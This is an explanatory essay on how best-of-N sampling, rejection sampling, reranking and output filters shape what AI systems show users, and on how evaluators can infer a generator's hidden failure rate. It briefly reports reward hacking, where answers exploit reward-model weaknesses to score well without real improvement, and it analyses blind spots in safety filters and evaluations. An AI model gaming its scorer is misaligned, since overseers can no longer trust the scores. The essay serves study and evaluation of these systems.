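# Whose values an AI output reflects when it is selected from many candidates

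## How one answer is chosen from many candidates

Most AI systems that answer in text use a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. In many of these systems, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a second component picks the one that the user sees or blocks answers that fail a test. Researchers call these inference-time or test-time methods because the selection happens while the system is answering. People commonly read a system's answers as evidence of what the underlying model favours, but if the second component has discarded most of the model's answers, the remaining one is also evidence about that component.

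A small case comes from Google's research chatbot Meena. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, printed ten answers that the model produced to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Four of them, shortened, were these:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "I love the beach. … Just open water." | −12.98 |
| "It's dark and mysterious. … I moved to Hawaii a year ago" | −14.03 |
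| "I've been to Hawaii but I'm not one for the beach" | −15.36 |
| "It's pretty and soothing." | −17.19 |

Meena's rule was to return the answer with the highest score, so a user would have seen only the first. The score here was the probability the model assigned to the text, adjusted for length. A rule that favoured short replies would have returned "pretty and soothing", and one that favoured personal detail might well have picked the second answer, whose supposed speaker is studying marine biology. Depending on the rule, the user could conclude that the chatbot loves the beach or dislikes it, even though the model is the same. This leaves open whether the love of the beach belongs to the model, to the scoring rule, or only to the two together. The question matters little here, but it matters more when the prompt is about suicide or an election.

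The generator is the language model that produces the answers. A candidate is one complete answer sampled from the generator, before any selection. The selector is whatever chooses among candidates or blocks them, and it can be a trained scoring model, a classifier, a software test, another language model or a person. The system is the generator and selector together, which is what the user interacts with. The generator and selector are roles, and one neural network can fill both, as in Meena.

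### Why one prompt has many answers

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over responses. In practice, a response is generated one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. An early draw can change the rest of the response; for example, the candidate that disclaims the beach began with "Well".

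Temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 3 and 1, it picks the first 88% of the time at temperature T = 1, 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the top token approaches 100%, so the same prompt keeps giving the same answer. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that high temperatures favour rarer words that suit the context, such as names, but risk producing wrong ones, while low temperatures favour common words that are safe but unspecific. They chose T = 0.88 and twenty candidates per reply.

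The most probable answer is a poor guide to what a model usually produces. The Meena team also ran beam search, which looks for high-probability texts instead of drawing at random. Seven of the top ten results were versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and the other three asked why the user didn't like the ocean. All ten scored far above the best of the sampled answers, and none appeared among the samples.

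### Scoring, discarding and blocking

Much of the research uses a reward model as the selector. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people, or some other judge, would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained an early one at OpenAI. Hired labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and marked the better one. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarise, gave it an extra output for a single score r, and trained it to minimise

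−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)),

where x is the post, y₁ the summary the labeller preferred, y₀ the other one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty shrinks as the preferred summary pulls ahead. No one writes down what makes a summary good; the model picks up whatever separates the winners from the losers in the labellers' choices. Those choices are not unanimous. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. And since only the difference between two scores enters the formula, a score is meaningful only beside other answers to the same prompt.

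Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use such scores. The generator produces N candidates independently, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. At N = 1 the reward model has no influence, and a larger N gives it more candidates to choose from. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's report on a model that answers questions using a web browser, tested 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Human judges preferred the top-scoring answer of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

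A larger N does not guarantee a better answer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that, for three generators working on school mathematics problems, the selector's score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. This is usually called reward hacking, which Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe as exploiting weaknesses in the reward model to score well without real improvement. They also prove that, under minimal conditions on the quality of the generator and the reward model, selection with a well-chosen N is optimal when measured by how often the selected answer wins a head-to-head comparison.

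Best-of-N always returns something, even if every candidate is bad. Rejection sampling returns a candidate only if it passes a test, and otherwise discards it and has the generator produce another. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of these methods, gives the example of discarding every output that is not valid JSON, a strict data format. The test does not rank the answers that pass, so they keep the relative odds that the generator gave them. Suppose a generator produces answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the test rejects A. Users will see B 75% of the time and C 25%, which is still a ratio of three to one.

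Real procedures can combine accepting a candidate that is good enough with picking the best one. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) accepts a single reasoning step if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise has the model try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If all of them fail, it accepts the highest scorer, so on hard cases the method becomes best-of-N. The threshold can also vary. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a reward model from choices in which labellers could reject every candidate, and assumes that the threshold for "good enough" is higher for a factual question than for a creative one. Jacobson and colleagues tested a method in simulation that draws a second batch of candidates only if the best score so far is under a threshold, which is lower the longer the first batch took. The same question might then be answered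 from more candidates when the server is quiet than when it is busy.

Reranking, the general term for putting candidates in order by some score, includes best-of-N as the case where only the top one survives. Google's later chatbot LaMDA combined it with a threshold. As Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe it, the system dropped candidates whose predicted safety was too low, ranked the rest by

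3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

and sent the winner. The team chose the factor of three because it worked well on their metrics. It also settles how much interest the system will give up for the sake of making sense, and that decision lies in the selector.

Majority voting can select an answer without a trained score. The system returns the most common answer, which pulls the output towards what the generator already tends to produce. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists voting alongside two alternatives, a second copy of the model that checks the work and a learned scoring model. With the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Users could not turn on this kind of sampling at the time.

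An output filter blocks or replaces an answer judged unacceptable, and it can work even when there is only one candidate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed users its reasoning, but Anthropic hid any part that contained potentially harmful material and displayed a notice that the rest of the reasoning was unavailable. The hidden part stayed in the model's reasoning and could still influence the final answer.

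A user who presses "regenerate" until she likes a reply is doing rejection sampling by hand, with her own taste as the test. If she then posts the reply, her readers can't tell whether it was the first or the fifteenth. People may also select from outputs that a system has already selected. Adiwardana and colleagues hand-picked the sample conversations in their paper, and Meena's ranking rule had already chosen every reply in them.

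Many papers say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-N, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. A heading in *WebGPT* reads "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) lists "Best-of-K rejection sampling" alongside filtering by threshold. In statistics, as *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) explains, rejection sampling means drawing a candidate and then accepting or discarding it, with a probability of acceptance that depends on how much likelier the candidate is under a chosen target distribution than under the generator. A pass/fail test is the special case in which that probability is one or zero. Drawing more samples in best-of-N keeps pushing the output towards whatever scores highest, whereas with a fixed pass/fail test it makes it more likely that something passes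 but leaves the mix of passing answers unchanged.

Reranking was first used in parsing and speech recognition, and between 2020 and 2022 it spread to chatbots and text assistants with Meena, OpenAI's summariser, WebGPT and LaMDA. In 2026 it is ordinary practice. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2026) calls best-of-N the standard recipe for using a reward model at answering time, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* says that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation at answering time.

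### Selecting answers and training on them

None of these procedures changes the generator's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine which answers it produces. If the selector is removed, the generator works as it did before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that best-of-N uses the reward model as a reranker and not as a training objective. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) similarly distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes weights, from steering, which changes only how the system produces its output.

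Developers can also train a model on the answers that a selector picked. In the method Lambert calls "rejection sampling", they sample several answers to each of a set of prompts, score them all with a reward model and fine-tune the generator on the highest-scoring ones. The generator then tends to produce such answers without a selector. The rule for picking answers affects which prompts they come from. In a worked example with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the best answer per prompt gives one from every prompt, while keeping the five best overall gives two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. If scores are not comparable across prompts, the second rule may favour topics on which the reward model gives inflated scores.

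The same reward model can be used both to select answers and to train the generator. In *WebGPT*, selection among 64 answers beat the plain model in 68% of comparisons, reinforcement learning against the same reward model beat it in 58%, and combining the two did little better than selection alone. Thoppilan and colleagues used LaMDA's scorers to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000, fine-tuned the generator on the remainder, and then ran the scorers again on its live candidates. The scorers had therefore already shaped the generator, which complicates the question of whether LaMDA's safe answers came from the generator or the selector.

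### Typical behaviour, visible behaviour and values

Typical behaviour is the distribution of the generator's answers before any selection. It depends on the model version and the temperature, since training and settings also shape the answers. Visible behaviour is the distribution of answers that reach the user after selection. If 5 candidates in 100 contain an insult and a filter blocks every one, the typical rate of insults is 5% and the visible rate is zero. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not it shows, so the generator still has the disposition to insult.

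A model's own output is easy to confuse with the output of the full system, even in careful work. *WebGPT* prints an answer to a randomly chosen question and labels it "not cherry-picked", which is true of the question, but the answer is the best of 64 candidates. Safety tests can instead leave out part of the system. The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without its system-level safeguards, whereas the deployed product adds classifiers, so those figures describe a model that ordinary users never use on its own.

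Values are stable tendencies to favour some outcomes or answers over others. The word does not imply consciousness, and it applies to selectors as well as generators. A reward model that scores cautious answers above frank ones over thousands of prompts favours caution. Because the tendency must be stable, Meena's "I love the beach" does not reveal a value in the generator; another sample from the same model denied liking the beach. If 95 of 100 unselected samples had praised the beach, however the user worded the question, that would be good evidence of a value in the generator. If 95 of 100 answers that users saw had praised it, that would be good evidence of a value in the system as a whole, but would not show how much the generator had contributed.

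## How much of a selected answer comes from the selector

A selector only changes how likely each of the generator's answers is to reach the user, unless it is a filter that substitutes a stock message. One way to measure a selector's contribution is therefore to compare each answer's probability before and after selection. For best-of-N and pass/fail filters, this comparison takes only a few lines of algebra.

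### What best-of-N does to each answer

Take one particular answer, and let p be the probability that the generator produces it. Let F be the share of the generator's output that scores below it, and assume that no two different answers have the same score. The system returns this answer if one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces it, and the chance that the rest all score lower is F multiplied by itself N − 1 times. The probability that the user sees the answer is therefore

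N × Fᴺ⁻¹ × p.

This ignores the chance of drawing the same answer twice. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) defend that simplification in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, arguing that any one long text is very improbable. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derived the exact version, (F + p)ᴺ − Fᴺ, which allows for repeats. The two versions are almost identical when p is tiny.

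Since F is at most 1, best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. With 16 candidates the multipliers look like this:

| Share of output scoring below the answer | Multiplier at N = 16 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13.8 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1/2,048 |

The selector makes answers in roughly the top 17% more likely and all others less likely. It can raise an answer's chances at most 16-fold but can lower them almost without limit, and even an answer from the middle of the range nearly disappears. Users therefore can't see much of the selector's effect, because they never see the answers it rejects.

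### Counting the selector's contribution in bits

KL divergence combines these multipliers into a single number by averaging their logarithms over the answers the system returns. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit corresponds to a doubling of probability. Natural logarithms give it in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-N, the logarithm of the multiplier is log N + (N − 1) log F. The winner's F behaves like the largest of N numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and its natural logarithm averages −1/N. Putting that in gives

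KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. No single answer can gain more than log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Doubling the number of candidates raises that limit by only one bit.

Researchers had long used this formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the generator can give just two answers, each half the time, and the selector prefers one of them. Best-of-N then returns the preferred answer with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ. This probability can at most double, from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula keeps growing with N.

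This is because repeated answers give the selector nothing new to choose from. The line from 0 to 1 can be divided into stretches, one per answer, ordered from lowest score to highest, with each stretch's length equal to its answer's probability. Drawing an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-N keeps the rightmost of N points. The formula measures how far selection shifts the chosen point, but the user sees only which stretch the point fell in. Grouping the points in each stretch can hide some of the shift and can never add to it.

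The correction is negligible for long answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. With 16 candidates and no answer more likely than one in a million, that is less than a thousandth of a nat. The correction matters more for short factual questions. When they tested the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on one of Google's Gemma models, the formula was far off at around 20 candidates, because the model kept giving the same answers.

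Choosing the best of 16 candidates adds at most 4 bits, which is very little compared with the information in a long answer. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay about AI-generated illustrations, Gwern guesses that English in a narrow domain carries perhaps less than half a bit per character. At half a bit, a 1,000-character answer takes 500 bits to specify, meaning the generator gives that exact text a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰⁰. Best-of-16 can raise this to at most one in 2⁴⁹⁶. The half-bit figure is rough, but even if the true figure were a fifth of that, the generator would still account for at least 96 of the 100 bits. By this measure, the generator supplies nearly everything in a selected answer, including the language, facts, examples and their order.

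### The cost of a filter

For a pass/fail filter the calculation is shorter. Let A be the acceptance rate, the share of candidates that pass. If the system keeps drawing until one passes, each passing answer's probability rises from p to p/A, and each failing answer's falls to zero. Every answer that the user can see has the same multiplier, 1/A, so there is nothing to average, and

KL = −log A.

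A filter that blocks half of all candidates applies one bit of selection. One that blocks the 5% of candidates containing an insult applies 0.07 bits, and one that blocks 99% applies 6.6. If a fraction A of candidates passes the filter, the system needs 1/A draws on average to find one that passes, so each additional bit doubles the average number of draws.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result the "filtered model" and proves that, of all the distributions in which every answer passes, it is the closest to the original generator. In this sense a filter is the least intrusive way to guarantee that nothing failing the test gets through. Best-of-N can now be compared with a filter of equal cost:

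| Candidates in best-of-N | Most bits one answer can gain | Average bits | Acceptance rate of a filter with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 16% |
| 64 | 6 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.5 | 0.3% |

Choosing the best of 16 candidates moves the output about as far from the generator's distribution as discarding the worst 84% and picking at random from the rest, but the two methods produce different mixtures of answers. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which the generator produces 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, in order from worst to best. A filter that blocks the worst answer moves the output 0.51 bits from the generator's distribution and raises the best answer's share from 10% to 14%. Best-of-3 moves it slightly less, 0.46 bits, and raises that share to 27%.

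### One bit can decide what matters

Bits measure how much the selector narrowed the possibilities, not how much anyone cares which one is selected. So if the generator supplies 496 of the 500 bits, it doesn't follow that the answer reflects the generator's values in about that proportion.

Suppose a generator complies with a dangerous request half the time and refuses the other half, and a selector scores every refusal above every compliant answer. With 16 candidates, the system refuses 99.998% of the time. The choice between complying and refusing is one bit of information, and it comes from the selector. The refusal's tone, explanation and suggested alternatives may amount to several hundred bits, all from the generator. But anyone asking whose values the refusal reflects is mostly asking about the choice to refuse.

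Selection can turn a system that usually complies into one that usually refuses, even when the generator isn't evenly divided between the two. If the generator refuses only 10% of the time, best-of-16 with the same selector refuses 81% of the time. This shift accounts for about 2 of the 2.6 bits the selector contributes on average, and the other 0.6 bits go to choosing among answers of the same kind. Well over 90% of the information in a long refusal still comes from the generator.

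Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-8 selection and asked it to list dirty words. It replied "I'm afraid that's not something I support", whereas the original model had replied "how about this?" Each reply is a single sample, so the example illustrates the selector's influence but doesn't measure it. By the formula, the selector contributes about 1.7 bits in best-of-8.

Conversely, a selector can apply many bits of selection to features with no moral weight. If it accepts only a rare data format, or only answers starting with a certain letter, it may reject 99 candidates in 100. That is more than six bits of selection, but it doesn't favour any view over another.

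Divergence is also an average, and averaging over prompts can hide the cases that matter most. A filter that blocks half of the candidates on one prompt in a hundred, and none on the others, has an average divergence of 0.01 bits. If that one prompt is about suicide, the average is badly misleading. Gui and colleagues warn that different models at the same divergence can have "radically different qualitative behavior". In their experiments, some of the training methods they compared with their own nearly doubled the average length of answers, and the estimated divergence did not reflect this change.

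The KL divergence between answers with and without selection limits how much the selector can have changed. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that if scores run from 0 to R, selection can raise the average score by at most R × √(KL/2), with KL in nats. If refusals score 1 and all other answers score 0, this becomes a limit on the change in refusal rate. For a given prompt, a divergence of 0.01 bits can change that rate by at most 6 percentage points, and one bit by at most 59. A very low divergence on a prompt is therefore good evidence that the selector did not decide the outcome, but a few bits are enough for it to have decided almost anything.

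### The selector can choose only from what the generator offers

A selector's power also depends on how often the generator produces suitable answers. If the generator gives an answer with probability 1%, the chance that it appears at least once among N candidates is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This chance is 15% with 16 candidates, and reaching 95% takes 299. For an answer with probability 0.01%, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 candidates. If the generator never gives an answer, the selector can't choose it however many candidates there are.

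Beirami and colleagues show how abrupt this can be, using a generator with five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. After a few dozen candidates, the system returns the second-best answer almost every time. Adding more candidates changes very little until the number approaches 10,000, when the best answer starts to appear. Someone who tested the system with no more than 1,000 candidates might well conclude that the selector ranked the second-best answer highest.

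The generator must put enough probability on the answers that the selector would score highly, a requirement theorists call coverage. Aminian and colleagues measure it with a quantity that, when only the top-scoring answers count, equals one divided by the probability of drawing one of them. For the answer with a 1% probability, this is 100, which is also the average number of draws needed to find it.

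Coverage depends on the prompt and the sampling settings, so someone who developed neither the generator nor the selector can also affect the result. A commenter on the forum post *replicating the replication crisis with gpt 3* argued that selection can lift good samples from one in a hundred to near certainty, while bad prompting can push them down to one in billions or worse. The figures are illustrative, but the asymmetry is real, because generating 299 candidates is feasible and generating billions usually isn't. The commenter's extreme case is a temperature of zero, where all the candidates are identical, so the selector contributes no bits and can't correct a wrong answer. At a temperature of 1, the same model with ranking might get it right almost every time.

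The selector can only choose among answers the generator writes, which limits what we can credit to the selector. If a system returns a kind and thoughtful answer, the selector may be the reason the user saw it instead of a curt one, but the generator must have been able to write it reasonably often, and the same is true of a cruel answer.

### Curation in several rounds

People who work with AI-generated images often select many times over, and Gwern's essay tries to count the bits that this adds. The example is an illustration made with the image generator Midjourney for the site's error page, showing an eye in a jar. Gwern's upper limits for each human contribution are:

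| Contribution | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Earlier ratings that taught Midjourney Gwern's taste | 13 |
| A reference image for the style | 9 |
| A text prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| 5–10 rounds of choosing the best of four images | 20 |
| Erasing and redrawing one part | 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |

The total is under 65 bits. Gwern estimates that a careless blog illustration, which uses the first image from a prompt of one to three words, embodies fewer than 10 bits. The careful picture has about six times as much information, and Gwern thinks it took closer to a hundred times the effort.

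Some of these numbers are unreliable. The 13 bits for taste are the base-2 logarithm of 9,000, the number of past ratings. That is the information needed to pick out one rating, and the ratings together could hold far more. For the rounds of selection, 2 bits per round is the maximum. By the best-of-N formula, a round of best-of-4 averages 0.9 bits, so the whole process gives 5 to 9 bits instead of 20. Gwern says the entries are upper limits, since a person's choices are partly predictable.

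The selector's contribution adds up over rounds. Ten rounds of four images come to only 40 images but can contribute up to 20 bits, while a selector that chose only once would need about a million candidates to contribute as much. This is possible because a curator can ask for variations on the previous winner, so each choice changes what the generator offers next. For text, Beirami and colleagues discuss a similar method that selects after each block of an answer instead of waiting for the end, and generally achieves similar results with a tenth as many candidates. The 4-bit limit for best-of-16 thus applies to a single choice at the end, and a selector that intervenes repeatedly can have much more influence.

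Curators use some of their bits of selection to remove defects rather than to choose what an image conveys. Gwern complains of wasting bits on images with mangled hands, and notes that a better generator would never produce them. As generators improve, curators have fewer defects to remove, so a larger share of their selection reflects what they want the picture to convey.

### Filtered models and trained models

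When developers use the selector's scores for training instead, a common method is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which raises the generator's average score, minus a penalty β × KL for moving away from the original. If r is an answer's score, the ideal result gives it a probability proportional to

p × exp(r/β).

Gui and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has the same form as best-of-N. Both multiply the original generator's probability of an answer by a factor that rises with the answer's score. In best-of-N the factor depends only on the answer's rank, whereas in reinforcement learning it depends on the size of the score, so an answer that scores far above all others can gain much more probability than it would under best-of-N.

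Best-of-N selection and ideal training on the same score can produce exactly the same distribution of answers. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) work out that, for single-step outputs, this requires log F to rise linearly with the score. The condition follows from the identity Fᴺ⁻¹ = exp((N − 1) log F), which means that every best-of-N system has the same distribution of answers as an ideally trained model whose reward is log F and whose penalty β is 1/(N − 1).

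The two are often still close when the scores don't fit that pattern. Gui and colleagues compared them by win rate, the share of contests in which a selected answer outscores an unselected one. For best-of-N this is N/(N + 1), because an extra draw has a 1 in N + 1 chance of outscoring all N candidates. They derived the highest possible win rate at each level of divergence, and best-of-N falls short of it by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at N = 2.

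Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that as answers get longer, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the ideal trained model shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that each token is independent of the others and that scores add up token by token, neither of which is true of real language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed the independence assumption to let each token depend on a limited stretch of preceding text. Yang and colleagues also tried random generators and scores with more than 1,000 possible answers, and found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats between the two methods at every N up to 1,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that reward models trained on more comparisons led to better answers, and that the improvement followed the same curve whether the researchers used best-of-N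 or an idealised version of reinforcement learning.

By Yang and colleagues' theorem, matching a trained model takes N = exp(KL) candidates, where KL is the distance training has moved the model, measured in nats. That is about 22,000 candidates for 10 nats and 485 million for 20. Best-of-N in practice therefore resembles a lightly trained model, and training can move a model much further than selection feasibly can.

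Within that range, a trained model and a filtered one are nearly equivalent. If they give the same answers with the same frequencies, a user could not tell them apart by reading those answers, and the labels "trained" and "filtered" describe how the developers built each system, not how it behaves. This undermines the natural claim that the trained model has good values while the filtered one merely has a censor in front of it. The distinction can still matter, but for reasons beyond the answers themselves, such as the fact that removing the selector brings back the filtered system's original generator.

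The equivalence is also between best-of-N and an ideal result that real training may not reach. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) describes a molecule generator that can shift its output towards a chosen property. After the shift, its output still diverged from the ideal distribution 51–56% as much as the unshifted model's did. For the stronger shifts, best-of-N balanced reward and divergence better, though it took N times as much computation.

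Training with pass/fail rewards can also make a model repeat a few passing answers. In theory, as the penalty β shrinks towards zero, the ideal trained model approaches Dymetman's filtered model, which keeps all the passing answers in their original proportions. But the reward is the same whether a model gives many different passing answers or repeats one, and repetition is much easier for a neural network to learn. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first and last digits match. The trained model could see only the previous digit when choosing the next. With moderate pressure to pass, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six passing sequences. With more pressure, the trained model put over 99% on 000 alone. Strong pressure produced a similar collapse even in a model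 that could represent the filtered distribution.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) think the same tendency causes language models to lose variety when developers train them to reason. They trained a model to approximate the filtered distribution instead. On a theorem-proving benchmark, it beat all earlier methods on coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. So a filtered model and a conventionally trained one may both pass the test nearly every time, but someone who asked each the same question fifty times could easily tell them apart by the variety of their answers.

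## What selected answers reveal about a model's usual behaviour

Most people see only the answers that a system has selected. To learn how the generator usually behaves, they have to estimate how often it writes bad answers from how often they see them. That estimate depends heavily on the number of candidates and the selector's accuracy, which people can't determine from the answers alone.

### No failures in 10,000 answers

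Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and let p now be the probability that a candidate from the generator is bad. Suppose also that the candidates are independent and that the selector is perfect, meaning it scores every good answer above every bad one. Best-of-N then returns a bad answer only if all N candidates are bad, which has probability pᴺ.

Now suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 visible answers and finds nothing wrong. Drug-safety researchers face the same situation when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule they use. If n patients took the drug and none had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. The reason is that at a true rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%. For 10,000 clean answers, the limit on the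 visible failure rate is therefore 3 in 10,000. The limit on the generator's own failure rate is the Nth root of that:

| Candidates | Upper limit on the generator's failure rate after 10,000 clean answers | Clean answers needed to lower the limit to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 4 | 13% | 30,000 |
| 16 | 60% | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 64 | 88% | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A generator that never fails would also produce a clean record, but the record does very little to distinguish it from one that fails often. At N = 16, a generator that fails 40% of the time has a 99.6% chance of producing 10,000 selected answers without a visible failure. An evaluator with access to the generator could learn far more by switching off the selector and reading 30 answers.

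The limit on visible failures also still allows many failures in a large deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, assuming that queries are independent. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion answers could include 300,000 bad ones.

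### Prompts on which the generator nearly always fails

The calculation so far gives every prompt the same failure rate. In reality, a generator fails much more often on some prompts than on others, and selection changes which prompts the failures come from.

Suppose the generator fails 90% of the time on a hard 1% of prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 10.8%, and the hard prompts account for 8% of its failures. With a perfect selector and 16 candidates, the system fails 18.5% of the time on the hard prompts, since 0.9¹⁶ is 0.185, and about once in 10¹⁶ answers on the others. The overall visible failure rate drops to 0.19%, almost all of it from the hard prompts. An evaluator who tried 200 randomly chosen prompts would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures. A user whose work involved the hard prompts would see one answer in five or six fail.

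If the evaluator did measure the 0.19% and took its 16th root, as though every prompt had the same failure rate, they would estimate a generator failure rate of 67%, six times the true figure. Variation between prompts can only make this estimate too high, because it raises the visible rate for a given average failure rate. The 60% in the table is therefore still a valid upper limit on the average.

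### Selectors that make mistakes

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of bad answers and no good ones, and the system redraws until an answer passes. If half of the generator's answers are bad, then out of 1,000 candidates, 500 good answers and 5 bad ones pass, so about 1% of visible answers are bad. The filter has reduced the odds that an answer is bad from 1:1 to 1:100. Any pass/fail filter multiplies these odds by the share of bad answers it passes, divided by the share of good answers it passes.

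A visible failure rate of 1% can therefore come from very different generators:

| Share of bad answers the filter blocks | Generator's failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

In best-of-N sampling, drawing more candidates reduces visible failures if the selector is perfect, but can increase them if it makes mistakes. Suppose the generator fails half the time, and the selector scores one bad answer in a hundred above every good answer. Each candidate then has a 0.5% chance of being one of these overrated bad answers. The selector picks one 7.7% of the time with 16 candidates and 27% of the time with 64, because each extra draw is another chance to produce one. These visible failures mostly reflect the selector's flaw, so an evaluator who saw the 7.7% and assumed a perfect selector would put the generator's failure rate at 85% instead of 50%.

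### What an evaluator needs to know

The visible failure rate and the acceptance rate together still do not determine p, the generator's failure rate. Suppose 50.5% of candidates pass the filter and just under 1% of the visible answers are bad. A generator that fails 50% of the time would produce these figures with the filter described above. So would a generator that fails 25% of the time, if its filter blocked 98% of bad answers and a third of good ones.

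A sample of rejected candidates does. In the first case every rejected candidate is bad, and in the second only about half are. If A is the acceptance rate, v the failure rate among visible answers and r the failure rate among rejected candidates, then

p = A × v + (1 − A) × r.

The same formula works for best-of-N with A = 1/N, since one candidate in N reaches the user. It requires no assumptions about how good the selector is or how prompts vary. Reading 200 randomly chosen rejected candidates is enough to estimate r to within about 7 percentage points.

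Without rejected candidates, the evaluator needs the filter's error rates. Let B be the share of all candidates that the filter blocks, s the share of bad answers it blocks, and c the share of good answers it passes. Then

p = (B + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate the true prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. If a filter blocks good and bad answers almost equally often, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. Evaluators measure s and c by having people label a sample of answers. Reusing those figures for a new generator assumes that the filter makes the same mistakes on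 its answers, but a new generator may well fail in ways the filter misses.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is a company's study of its own product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. If a gate flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate from its output. The gate missed the defects at least partly because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the grades from a language model that also assessed the conversations and had recorded a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220. Someone who entered the grader's measured accuracy in the correction formula would therefore have used the error rates of the wrong component.

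Discarded answers are easy to study if someone keeps them. In drug discovery, chemists drop many compounds on safety grounds before anyone tests them, so models that predict toxicity learn only from the compounds that remain. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, point out that if a safety rule kept a whole class of compounds from ever being tested, reweighting the existing data cannot recover what the tests would have found, and that exclusion does not prove toxicity. Both points apply to rejected answers, except that generating and reading another hundred answers takes little effort. An outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for access to these answers, and for the number of candidates (N), the acceptance rate and the filter's error rates.

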